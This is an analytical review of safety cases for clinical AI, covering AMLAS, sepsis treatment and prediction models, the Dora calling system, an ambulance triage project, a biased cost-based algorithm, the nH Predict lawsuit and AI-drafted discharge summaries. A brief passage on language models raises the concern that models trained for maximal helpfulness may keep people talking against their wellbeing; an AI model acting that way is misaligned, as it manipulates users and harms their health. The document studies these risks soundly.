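Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a move away from checking compliance with fixed rules. The regulator set goals, and the operators, who knew their plants best, had to show how they met them. The offshore oil and rail industries adopted safety cases after their own disasters. High-rise housing did so most recently, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

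Medicine adopted safety cases late. Makers of health IT in England have had to submit them since 2013 (Sujan and Habli, 2023, *Changing the patient safety mindset*). In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration introduced them for infusion pumps. Its final guidance, issued in 2014, recommends that manufacturers include a safety assurance case when they apply to sell a new pump.

Nobody can read a learned model's rules line by line, so its safety case has to rely on how the developers chose the data, trained the model and tested it.

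### AMLAS: assuring the learned part

Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is a method from the University of York for building this part of the argument. It has six stages, illustrated here with a model that predicts which patients will need aftercare.

| Stage | What the team has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | How the model could contribute to a hazard in the service where staff will use it | If the model misses a patient, nobody books her nurse |
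| 2. Safety requirements | What the model must achieve to control that hazard, and under what conditions | It finds at least 90% of patients who need aftercare on the day of admission |
| 3. Data management | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | The records include living situation and Barthel Index |
| 4. Model learning | The team can justify its choice of model and how it trained it | It accepts more false alarms in order to miss fewer patients |
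| 5. Model verification | The model meets its requirements on data that the developers did not use | It finds 90% in records from a later year |
| 6. Deployment | The model still meets them inside the hospital's own systems | Planners see the prediction in time, and someone counts missed patients every month |

The hospitals' initial dataset in the German discharge project lacked both items in the example, so at stage 3 the team would have had to find the data or go back and weaken the requirement.

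NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* adapts AMLAS for manufacturers of healthcare products. It recommends involving clinicians in tasks such as describing the clinical pathway (stage 1), judging the data (stage 3) and testing the integrated system (stage 6). It also warns that a high score does not make a model safe. If 10 patients in 1,000 have a rare form of a disease, a model that misses all 10 can still be 99% accurate.

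Patients and treatments change, so NHS Digital wants manufacturers to write a requirement about data drift in stage 2 and show in stage 6 that the model meets it. The manufacturer and the hospital should also agree who monitors the model and who manages any changes to it. The guidance is weaker on what it calls soft constraints, such as trust. It tells engineers and clinicians to define these together and early, but doesn't explain how to test the result. It also sets no numerical thresholds, so two manufacturers could both follow it and accept very different risks.

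### The AI Clinician: four dangerous choices

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, used the principles of AMLAS to examine the AI Clinician, Imperial College London's system for recommending fluid and vasopressor doses in sepsis. From expert opinion and published research, they defined four dangerous choices, covering too little and too much of each treatment. They then looked for these choices in 984,269 decision points from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records.

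| Dangerous choice | Times it could have occurred | Times clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| A. No vasopressor and little or no fluid for a patient with very low blood pressure | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B. The maximum vasopressor dose for a patient with high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2,986 (3%) |
| C. No fluid for a patient with very low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
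| D. The maximum fluid dose for a patient with normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

The original model made choices A, B and D significantly less often than clinicians. For choice C, the difference could have been due to chance.

The researchers then changed how the model was scored in training. Originally, it gained points if a patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and lost points if the patient had died. In the new version, it also lost 30 points for any decision that matched one of the four descriptions, whatever happened to the patient later. The researchers found by trial and error that a penalty of 30 was large enough to change the model's behaviour. They then retrained the model on the same kind of records.

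| Who or what chose | Unsafe choices | Share of all decision points |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% |
| Original model | 20,079 | 2.0% |
| Retrained model | 18,929 | 1.9% |

The retrained model made 12% fewer unsafe choices than clinicians. The original model had already achieved more than half of that reduction, and the penalty removed a further 1,150 unsafe choices, or about 6%. The four counts for clinicians add up to 22,489, 1,000 more than the published total. This is not necessarily a mistake, since some decisions may match two descriptions and be counted twice, but the article does not explain the difference.

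The 1.9% figure also understates the danger, because most decision points could not have been unsafe under any of the four rules. At most 158,028 could have been, and the retrained model's choice was unsafe in at least 12% of those.

### What the AI Clinician study can support

No patient received treatment on the model's advice. The records cover only what happened after clinicians' decisions, so if the model would have given a vasopressor and the doctor did not, nobody knows how the patient would have responded. For this reason, Festor and colleagues did not assess the outcomes of safe and unsafe choices. They estimated how each approach would score on the model's own points system. The original model scored 99.5, the retrained one 90 and clinicians 0. Some fall was inevitable after the researchers added a penalty. These estimated scores are little guide to how many patients would live.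 The counts of unsafe choices also come from the training data, so they do not show how the model would behave with new patients.

The definitions of danger are approximate. Doctors do not agree on where low blood pressure begins, so the researchers repeated their comparison with a range of thresholds. For choices C and D, they used the pressure in a large vein near the heart as a sign of how much fluid a patient had. They call this a poor measure, but it was the closest one in the data.

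The 54% figure for choice A is a reason to doubt the label, because intensive care doctors probably do not neglect half of their patients with dangerously low blood pressure. Festor and colleagues found that clinicians made this choice more often when patients were less ill, and suggest that the clinicians may have decided to tolerate the low pressure. Some other patients were dying and no longer receiving active treatment, although the researchers had tried to exclude them. Choice B can also be deliberate, since some patients with bleeding around the brain need unusually high blood pressure.

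If many of these decisions were right, the penalty trained the model to treat patients whom doctors had good reason not to treat. The retrained model recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, which could mean it was helping undertreated patients or overtreating stable ones. The records are not enough to determine which.

The four rules also omit many hazards, including one that Festor and colleagues mention, giving rapid fluids to patients with heart failure. Nor did they estimate how often a doctor would reject the model's unsafe advice. In the later simulation, intensive care doctors stopped 83% of unsafe doses, but those doses were extreme, so the figure may be too high for other unsafe advice. Doctors could be much more likely to accept advice to do almost nothing for a patient with low blood pressure.

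The evidence therefore supports the modest claim that, in one set of past records, the retrained model made four kinds of questionable choice less often than clinicians did. Festor and colleagues describe their approach as necessary but not sufficient. They left out AMLAS's field testing, and nobody has yet completed the safety case that their study provides evidence for.

### A second sepsis model and a different danger

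Jia and colleagues developed the safety argument further. They used another published sepsis model, trained on the same database, and began with the clinical workflow around it. In their design, a doctor first decides on a dose, then sees the model's recommendation and makes the final decision. Two safety engineers, two machine learning engineers and an intensive care consultant looked for hazards in this workflow, concentrating on sudden large changes in vasopressor dose, which can cause a dangerous fall or rise in blood pressure.

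The team listed 19 possible causes, from a kinked tube to a doctor who accepts bad advice because of automation bias. Five concerned the model's design and training, and these led to the model's requirements. The most important was that sudden changes in the recommended dose "shall be close to clinician practice".

They then counted the patients for whom the dose jumped by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute from one step to the next. Among 2,160 test patients, clinicians had made such a jump for 60 (3%), and the original model recommended one for 756 (35%). The researchers gave the model information about the previous dose and added a penalty to its training:

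penalty = λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

Here λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero for a jump of 0.75 or less and grows with any excess. After retraining, the model recommended a large jump for 170 patients (8%).

Jia and colleagues conclude that the model meets the requirement. That is generous, because 8% is nearly three times the clinicians' rate. "Close" is undefined, so nobody can prove them wrong. The retrained model would have failed a requirement to stay within one percentage point above the clinicians' rate.

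The threshold also exempts some steep dose increases from the penalty. The model chooses among five dose levels, each represented by its median: 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786. A jump from 0 to the top level is 0.786, which counts as large. A jump from 0.04 to the top level is 0.746, which does not, although the dose rises almost twentyfold. The model could therefore improve its score by recommending a very small dose just before a very large one. The published figures do not show whether it did.

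The safety case states that the risk of giving fluids and vasopressors for sepsis "is controlled". Its diagram leaves the argument undeveloped for fluids and for five of the six vasopressor hazards. For the remaining hazard, a sudden dose change, it argues that six barriers protect the patient, including the doctor, the infusion pump alarm and the model's design. One barrier is that doctors can interpret the model, and the evidence for this is a ranking of the features that mattered most to a simpler imitation of the model. The ranking shows that the model uses sensible features, such as organ failure and blood pressure, but not that a doctor who sees the ranking would reject a bad dose. The experiments on explanations give little reason to assume that a doctor would.

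Both sepsis studies judge the model against clinicians, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classes as a comparative argument. Such an argument depends on a sound standard of comparison, and clinicians who apparently leave half of their patients with very low blood pressure untreated are a doubtful one. Neither team tested its model for the other's hazards. A model could avoid all four of Festor and colleagues' dangerous choices and still swing its doses up and down, or keep its doses perfectly smooth and leave low blood pressure untreated. The two aims can also conflict, since a patient whose blood pressure suddenly collapses may need a large dose increase at once. A complete safety case would have to address both together.

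### Dora: could anyone reasonably object?

A system can be safe for patients and still treat somebody unfairly. *Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) tries to build a case for Dora that covers more than safety. Dora is an automated voice system that telephones patients, for instance after cataract surgery, asks about their symptoms and identifies those who need to speak to a clinician. Twelve NHS trusts had commissioned it at the time.

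The case has the same structure as a safety case but a more ambitious main claim, that nobody affected by Dora could reasonably object to its use. Supporting claims cover Dora's benefits, its risks and the limits it places on people's control over their own lives. The next step is to assess whether these are distributed fairly among patients, clinicians, hospitals and the developer. For example, no group should bear risks without benefiting.

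The evidence on patients was fairly strong. Dora detected 94% of the cases that an eye specialist thought needed attention, although the true figure could have been as low as 85%. In a review of 1,015 calls, 742 patients completed the call, and 445 of them no longer needed an appointment (60% of completed calls, or 44% of everyone Dora rang).

The workshops found more uncertainty about the effects on clinicians. Dora might free them for more interesting work, or it might exhaust them by leaving them only difficult cases. Trainees could lose the practice that routine calls provide. Clinicians might also be blamed for a mistake, even though they have little say in whether their hospital adopts Dora and can't step in when it is calling 80 patients at once. Discharge staff would be in much the same position if an agent handled all the simple cases.

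The paper also reports that Dora serves some patients badly, including people who do not speak English well. It suggests letting patients choose a call from a person and giving them a number to ring with concerns.

The conclusion is less secure than these observations. Kaas and colleagues found no clearly unacceptable division of benefits and risks, but this finding assumes that the limits on clinicians' control are not "undue", which they leave open. The four workshops were discussions among the authors' own team, which makes it difficult to judge what other people could reasonably object to. Three of the six authors worked for Ufonia, which makes Dora. The team presented the results as interim and planned to include patients, frontline clinicians and regulators next.

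### An ambulance project that ran out of time

Emergency call operators miss about a quarter of cardiac arrests that happen outside hospital. The Danish company Corti developed an AI system that listens to calls and alerts the operator to a possible arrest. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, 2022) sets out a plan to build a safety case for using the system in Wales. The researchers would analyse the hazards, turn the results into requirements for the AI and its screen, and test the system in a simulated call centre.

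Evidence from elsewhere was not enough. In a Danish trial, the AI recognised cardiac arrests better than operators did, but its help did not significantly improve the operators' performance. The system also needed recordings of real emergency calls to understand Welsh accents and calls in Welsh, though there were few calls in Welsh to learn from.

*Information governance as a socio-technical process* (Rees, Holding and Sujan, 2023) reports that the ambulance service could not make the recordings anonymous, because a voice can identify a person. Asking callers for consent would have meant contacting people about what may have been the worst moment of their lives. Records are usually shared on the legal basis that patients expect the people treating them to have access. That basis did not seem to cover checking whether software is safe. Negotiations took more than 18 months of the two-year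 project.

The University of York's *ASsuring Safe artificial Intelligence in ambulance Service 999 Triaging (ASSIST)* reports that the team had specified the operating environment and begun the safety argument. Neither that page nor the paper by Rees and colleagues reports a finished safety case. York's *More than research* states that the Welsh ambulance service had not deployed the system, but Preston, Sujan and Habli list the project as completed.

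The project's participants learned a lot about sharing data, which may make the next attempt easier. A hospital planning a discharge agent could face the same obstacle, because it needs a legal basis before it can test the agent on its own patients' records. The hospital would be wise to establish that basis before setting a date for the safety case.

### Language models and the BIG argument

Writers on safety cases for language models in 2025 and 2026 have had more to say about what such a case should contain than about finished examples from clinical use. The fullest plan is the BIG argument of Habli and colleagues, whose name stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. It joins four arguments that researchers usually make separately:

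- The ethics argument covers the fair distribution of benefits and risks, as in the Dora study.
- The system argument covers the hazards of the whole service, both within the conditions the designers planned for and outside them.
- An argument about a model built for one purpose follows AMLAS.
- An argument about a general-purpose model covers its abilities, its safeguards and the results of attempts to make it misbehave.

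A discharge agent that runs on a commercial language model would need most of these. The model's developer would have to supply much of the evidence for the last one, since a hospital cannot inspect how the developer trained the model. The hospital would have to show that the agent copies doses correctly from the hospital's records and that a clinician on the ward has time to check the doses.

Habli and colleagues offer a template whose main parts are marked as undeveloped in its diagrams. They illustrate it with separate examples, such as a robot that helps people dress and a satellite that detects wildfires, rather than applying all four arguments to one clinical language model. The template still helps to prevent the common mistake of treating an AI developer's safety case as evidence that a model is safe for clinical use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*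 that safety cases now feature in the policies of leading AI developers. Those cases mostly address whether a model could do large-scale damage, for instance by helping somebody make a biological weapon, so a model could pass and still leave a blood thinner off a medicines list.

Experiments also suggest that a hospital cannot rely on a model's general test results. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave models 200 radiology questions under different conditions, such as with clean or conflicting evidence. The conditions affected every measure of safety more than model family did, and better accuracy did not reliably bring better safety. Answering these multiple-choice questions is very different from handling a discharge. But if the result holds more widely, evidence about a model is of little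 use in a safety case unless the model was tested as the hospital has set it up, with the same records, instructions and search tools.

The tests should also include hostile conditions. *SafeMed-R1* (2026) treats adversarial testing as a necessary part of a medical model's safety case, because cooperative questions do not show how a system fails under attack. The prompt injection tests in Arora and colleagues' delegation policy would provide this kind of evidence for the discharge agent.

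*Alignment Plausibility* (2026) raises the concern that the purpose of the models can conflict with good mental health support, because developers train them to be as helpful as possible and have a commercial interest in keeping people talking. The same conflict could arise after discharge. For example, when a patient writes that her stools have turned black, the best reply is a short one that gets her to a doctor.

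### Paperwork and confirmation bias

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people responsible for the safety case had largely assumed the Nimrod was already safe and treated the work as a formality. Critics have cited the review ever since as proof that a safety case can become a paperwork exercise.

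Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has similarly objected that developers who have to argue that their system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. This confirmation bias is a particular danger when they want to sell the system, and it is harder to detect in long documents. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), assurance cases can run to several hundred pages, and people still review them mostly by hand. The paper proposes that language models help with the reviewing while people stay involved, though a reviewer who trusted the model too much would introduce automation bias.

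Habli and colleagues accept that safety cases can turn into bureaucracy but blame this on organisations that adopt the document without the attitude behind it. That may be true, but the defence is too convenient because it could explain any failed safety case. Their notation is more practical, since a black square on a link in the diagram means that the safety case must justify that link with a separate argument, such as why the list of hazards should be trusted as complete. A hospital could also ask someone who gains nothing from the agent's approval to write the case against it.

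Jia and colleagues' study is good evidence against the charge of confirmation bias. The developers of the original sepsis model had checked that its advice looked sensible. Jia and colleagues found large dose jumps for 35% of patients only when they looked for one particular hazard, and this search led to a safer model. It is less clear that the diagram they drew afterwards added anything, and a team could do the same search without writing a safety case.

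### What happened when hospital teams wrote them

The best evidence from hospitals comes from work that did not involve AI. *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (Liberati, Martin and colleagues, 2023) studied nine NHS hospital sites whose staff wrote safety cases for their own services between 2011 and 2016. Several dealt with medicines or discharge. The researchers conducted 143 interviews and analysed 13 safety cases.

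Staff found the early stages useful. Mapping how patients moved through the hospital revealed hazards unknown to people who had worked there for years. The typical safety case identified 22 hazards, and one listed 99 ways the service could fail. Writing the argument was much harder. None of the 13 safety cases both claimed unambiguously that the service was safe and supported this with a strong argument, and some instead listed what the team had done.

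The teams were willing to report that their services were unsafe, which could count as evidence against confirmation bias. But they were not selling anything or applying to a regulator, and some hoped that bad news would persuade senior managers to give them money and staff, so their incentive was the opposite of a manufacturer's.

Liberati and colleagues could not establish whether safety cases made patients safer, partly because the data on care and outcomes were poor. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that other industries also lack conclusive evidence that safety cases work, and adopt them because they seem sensible. Sujan and Habli still think safety cases would be a valuable addition to patient safety practice. That is plausible, but the hospital study suggests that teams would first need safety specialists, more time and a service with clear boundaries. A discharge agent has clearer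 boundaries than a whole clinical service, though it still depends on staffing and on other computer systems that its developers don't control.

The study also found that some hazards came from staff shortages and incompatible computer systems, which even the hospital's board could not fix. Leaders had to choose between addressing a danger that a safety case predicted and one that had already injured somebody. One leader compared this to road crossings, which get funding only after someone has died. A hospital that commissions a safety case for a discharge agent should therefore decide beforehand who can refuse to switch the agent on, and how staff will handle discharges if that person does.

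## What deployed systems reveal about their requirements

Developers write most of a safety case before a system is used on ordinary patients. Once hospitals or insurers have used the system for a while, outsiders can sometimes compare what it did with what it was supposed to do. In several of the cases below, the software did roughly what its developers had built it to do, but a requirement was wrong, missing or impossible to check.

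### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

Many American health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex needs a dedicated team of nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are scarce, so health systems use algorithms to find the patients who would benefit most. In October 2019 the journal *Science* published an analysis of one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling other patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

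The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, and white patients had 3.8. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same help, even though the algorithm did not use race.

The researchers could explain this because they had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the target its developers trained it to predict, which outsiders seldom get for a commercial product. The target was each patient's total medical costs in the coming year. The algorithm predicted these about equally well for both groups. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average. The researchers suggest that Black patients face more barriers to getting care and have less trust in the health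 system.

In Zave and Jackson's terms, the requirement (R) was that the sickest patients get extra help, and the specification (S) was to rank patients by predicted cost. The false domain assumption (D) was that equally sick patients cost the same. A developer who tested only the accuracy of the cost predictions would have found nothing wrong.

The target was not a foolish choice. Saving money was one of the programme's aims, cost data are easy to obtain, and other developers used the same target. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* now tells developers to ask whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. The question is a good one, but a developer who believes in the target will simply answer yes. A requirement with a number is harder to satisfy by mistake:

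> At the score that triggers automatic selection, the average number of active chronic conditions shall not differ by more than 5% between racial groups. The developer shall test this before release, and the health system shall repeat the test every year.

The algorithm would have failed this test by a wide margin, since the difference was 26%.

The researchers then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the target.

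| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Moving from the first target to the last nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, which still accounted for a large part of the costs. Chronic conditions are also an imperfect target, because someone who rarely sees a doctor receives fewer diagnoses. However, laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were less healthy than white patients with the same score.

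Doctors did little to correct the error. Black patients made up 19.2% of the programme, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random from patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%. Other administrative factors also affected who joined, so these figures don't measure doctors' judgement alone. Still, they suggest that it is risky to rely on human review to make up for a badly chosen target.

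The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers then worked unpaid with the manufacturer on a better version.

### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems, a health records software company, released its first sepsis model in 2018. The model scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100, and the software alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

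The model was poor at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The model missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 hospital stays that involved sepsis, according to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. It nevertheless raised alerts for 18% of patients, or about 6,900 stays, of which 843 (roughly one in eight) involved sepsis.

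Epic had reported much better results. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis defined sepsis using billing codes. The researcher does not call the analysis wrong, but considers that definition imprecise and of little use to patients. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alert then is too late to help much. Patient Safety Solutions' summary of the study puts the patients whom the model caught and clinicians had missed at only 7%.

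A hospital that bought the model could have protected itself by specifying a test on its own patients:

> Before turning on alerts, the hospital shall run the model silently on its own patients for three months and choose a threshold. At that threshold, the model shall flag at least 60% of patients with sepsis before they meet the clinical definition. It shall flag no more than five patients for each one who develops sepsis.

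At the threshold in the 2021 study, the first model fails on both counts.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model that addressed earlier criticisms of the definition and inputs and lets each hospital adjust the model using its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It outperformed the first version at every site, but the results varied widely.

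| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that flags 60% of patients with sepsis | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients flagged for each one with sepsis | 8 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its cases if it used Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would get many more alerts than it needs if it used Michigan's threshold of 14. Epic's own tests gave an AUC between 0.83 and 0.86, and in this case independent researchers found something similar. But a hospital cannot determine its threshold from the vendor's AUC, even when that figure is accurate.

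The last row of the table shows how a definition can make a model look better than it is. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour unless the patient has had a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. At Michigan, the remaining patients made up 70% of sepsis cases, and the model flagged 60% of them, or about 42% of all cases. Many of the excluded patients were probably already very ill when they arrived, and no prediction could have helped them much. The hospital still has to find them some other way, and anyone writing a requirement for "60% of patients with sepsis" should specify whether it includes them.

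The estimated burden on staff also depends on whether a hospital counts patients or alerts, because the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes and one patient can set off many alerts. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis in the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce the number of alerts but would not make the remaining ones more accurate.

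Unlike a laboratory test, records from a working hospital can also be distorted by the model's own alerts. When the model flags a patient, her doctor may respond by ordering a blood culture and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the study's definition of sepsis, so they can help make the alert look correct. The definition also leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates did not rise when the new model replaced the old one, which makes a large distortion less likely. They did not measure whether fewer patients died.

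By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of its sepsis model, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that independent tests of the first version gave AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, so some of those organisations may get acceptable results from it. A hospital can find out where it falls in that range only by testing the model locally.

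### nH Predict in court

Much less evidence exists on tools that predict or organise discharge. The German project described earlier never piloted its complete system. The best-known product in use is nH Predict, and outsiders have learned about it mainly from journalists, a Senate investigation and a lawsuit.

The tool, which comes from UnitedHealth Group's naviHealth, projects how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for instance in a skilled nursing facility. UnitedHealth uses it for members of its Medicare Advantage plans, private insurance plans for older Americans under the public Medicare programme. Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward* reports that the families of two members who had died sued in 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth used the algorithm to wrongly refuse payment for care.

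InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes a second allegation, reported by the news organisation STAT, that internal documents show managers set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. UnitedHealth rejects the lawsuit's account. A spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* said the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions, which follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

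The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota has not decided who is right. In February 2025 it dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue. Those claims survived because UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, issued on 9 March 2026, postpones the question of whether nH Predict made coverage decisions until later in the case.

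That order requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the tool works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. It also covers the work of the company's AI review board and the incentives of staff who recommend care. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the source code, data, rules or medical guidelines behind the tool. The case could therefore end with a clear account of how the company used nH Predict but no public evidence of how accurate its predictions were.

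The order also cites a Senate investigation from October 2024, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The finding does not isolate the algorithm's effect, because UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time, and any of these could have raised the rate. The rate also does not show how many of the refusals were wrong.

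In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing about defences and damages, and the court had not approved the case as a class action. *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) opposes UnitedHealth's late attempt to add a defence against the claim that members had overpaid for their insurance. The court's *Scheduling Order* (2025) gave the parties until April 2027 to question each other's trial experts, and its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) moved some of the earlier deadlines. A trial before the middle of 2027 looks unlikely.

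The dispute is useful to engineers whatever the court decides, because it involves an oversight requirement that patients had no obvious way to check. The plan documents said that clinical staff and doctors make the decisions, but a name on a refusal letter does not show whether that person made the decision or only signed it.

The alleged 1% goal shows how a management target could turn advice into a decision without any change to the software. If it applied to each patient, a clinician dealing with a projected stay of 20 days could depart from the projection by about five hours. If it applied only to the average across many patients, she would have more freedom with each one, though she would have to offset every longer stay with shorter ones. An engineer could write:

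> A named clinician shall make every decision to end payment for care and shall record a reason based on the patient's current condition. Nobody shall set staff a target for matching the predicted length of stay. Every three months, clinicians who cannot see the predictions shall re-decide 200 randomly chosen cases.

The last sentence makes the first one testable. If 90% of the official decisions fall within a day of the prediction but only 55% of the blind ones do, the prediction is probably driving the official decisions, even if a doctor signed every one. If the two figures are about the same, the clinicians may simply agree with a good prediction.

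### Discharge summaries drafted by language models

Hospitals have studied AI-drafted discharge summaries more openly. The pilot closest to ordinary use took place on one medical unit at Stanford from August to October 2025. A system called MedAgentBrief, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the doctors' notes each night and drafted an account of each patient's hospital stay. Doctors received the drafts by email and decided whether to use them. They used AI text for 219 of 384 discharges (57%).

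Doctors gave feedback on 100 of the drafts. They reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and invented facts in only two. They judged that 88 could have done no harm even if sent unedited. They considered one likely to cause moderate harm, but Stanford University (2026) reports that independent reviewers later decided it posed no risk. Nobody reported a draft that could have caused severe harm.

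These are good results, but the 100 drafts were not a random sample. Doctors commented on 40% of the drafts they used but only 7% of those they did not use, and the unused drafts may well have included the worst. The ratings also depend on doctors noticing problems, and the experiments on checking suggest that they miss many omissions. Even in a random sample, finding no severe errors in 100 drafts would be compatible with a true severe-error rate of up to about 3%.

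The system's sources also limit what the drafts can contain. If the woman with pneumonia told only a nurse about her ibuprofen, and no doctor wrote it down, a system that reads only doctors' notes cannot include it. The requirement should therefore name the records the system must read, as well as the facts the summary must contain.

Doctors thought they saved more than ten minutes per summary, but the record system's logs showed they saved at most three. The median time fell from 10.7 to 7.8 minutes, which could be due to chance, and two of the seven doctors with earlier data took longer than before. Stanford's researchers suggest that correcting a draft feels like less effort than writing one. That may also help explain why burnout scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale of 0 to 4. But only about ten doctors answered both surveys, there was no comparison group, and everyone knew about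 the new tool.

A hospital that wants to save time should therefore require a saving measured from logs rather than reported in a survey. It should also check that staff are not saving time by reading less carefully. If its real aim is to reduce exhaustion, it should state that aim and measure exhaustion.

Blinded comparisons give a better idea of quality. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital compared 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which one in each pair a doctor had written. The AI summaries were less complete, about equally correct and more concise. Both kinds had a total score of 14 out of 15 across the three measures.

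The total score is a poor basis for a safety decision because a good score for brevity can offset a poor one for missing information. Leaving out a changed medicine, for example, makes a summary shorter. The trust ratings showed a difference that the total score hid. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the doctors' summaries and 85.3% of the AI versions, and they rejected nine AI versions (3.1%).

*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) covers 100 stays of three to six days at the University of California, San Francisco. Blinded reviewers rated the physician and AI summaries about equally overall. The AI summaries were more concise and coherent, but they were less comprehensive and more likely to contain errors. The reviewers considered the potential for harm low. Results could differ for longer and more complicated stays.

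*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* measured how much doctors edited summaries of 100 admissions to bring them up to a set standard. The doctors changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the text that other doctors had written. This is encouraging, although summaries by busy doctors are not a high standard for comparison. On a ward, a low rate of edits would be harder to interpret, since it could also mean that doctors had stopped reading the drafts.

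All of this suggests that a single quality score is the wrong requirement for a discharge summary. Omissions deserve their own limit:

> Every draft shall include each medicine that staff started, stopped or changed during the stay, each pending test result and each follow-up appointment. In a test on 300 past discharges, at least 99% of these items shall appear correctly, and no draft shall omit a change to a blood thinner, insulin or an opioid.

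### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and work much like nurse practitioners. A tool called AI Consult checks their notes during the visit and warns them of possible mistakes. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer named Njeri who heard an unusual sound in a baby's heart and credits the tool with helping catch a heart defect that might otherwise have gone untreated. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

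Penda arrived at the design in stages. Its first decision support system used fixed decision trees, which could not cope with the variety of problems that officers see. The first version of AI Consult used a language model, but officers had to ask for its advice. Penda audited 100 randomly chosen cases before developing version 2, which checks the notes automatically as the officer completes each part. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one. The officer can accept, change or ignore the advice.

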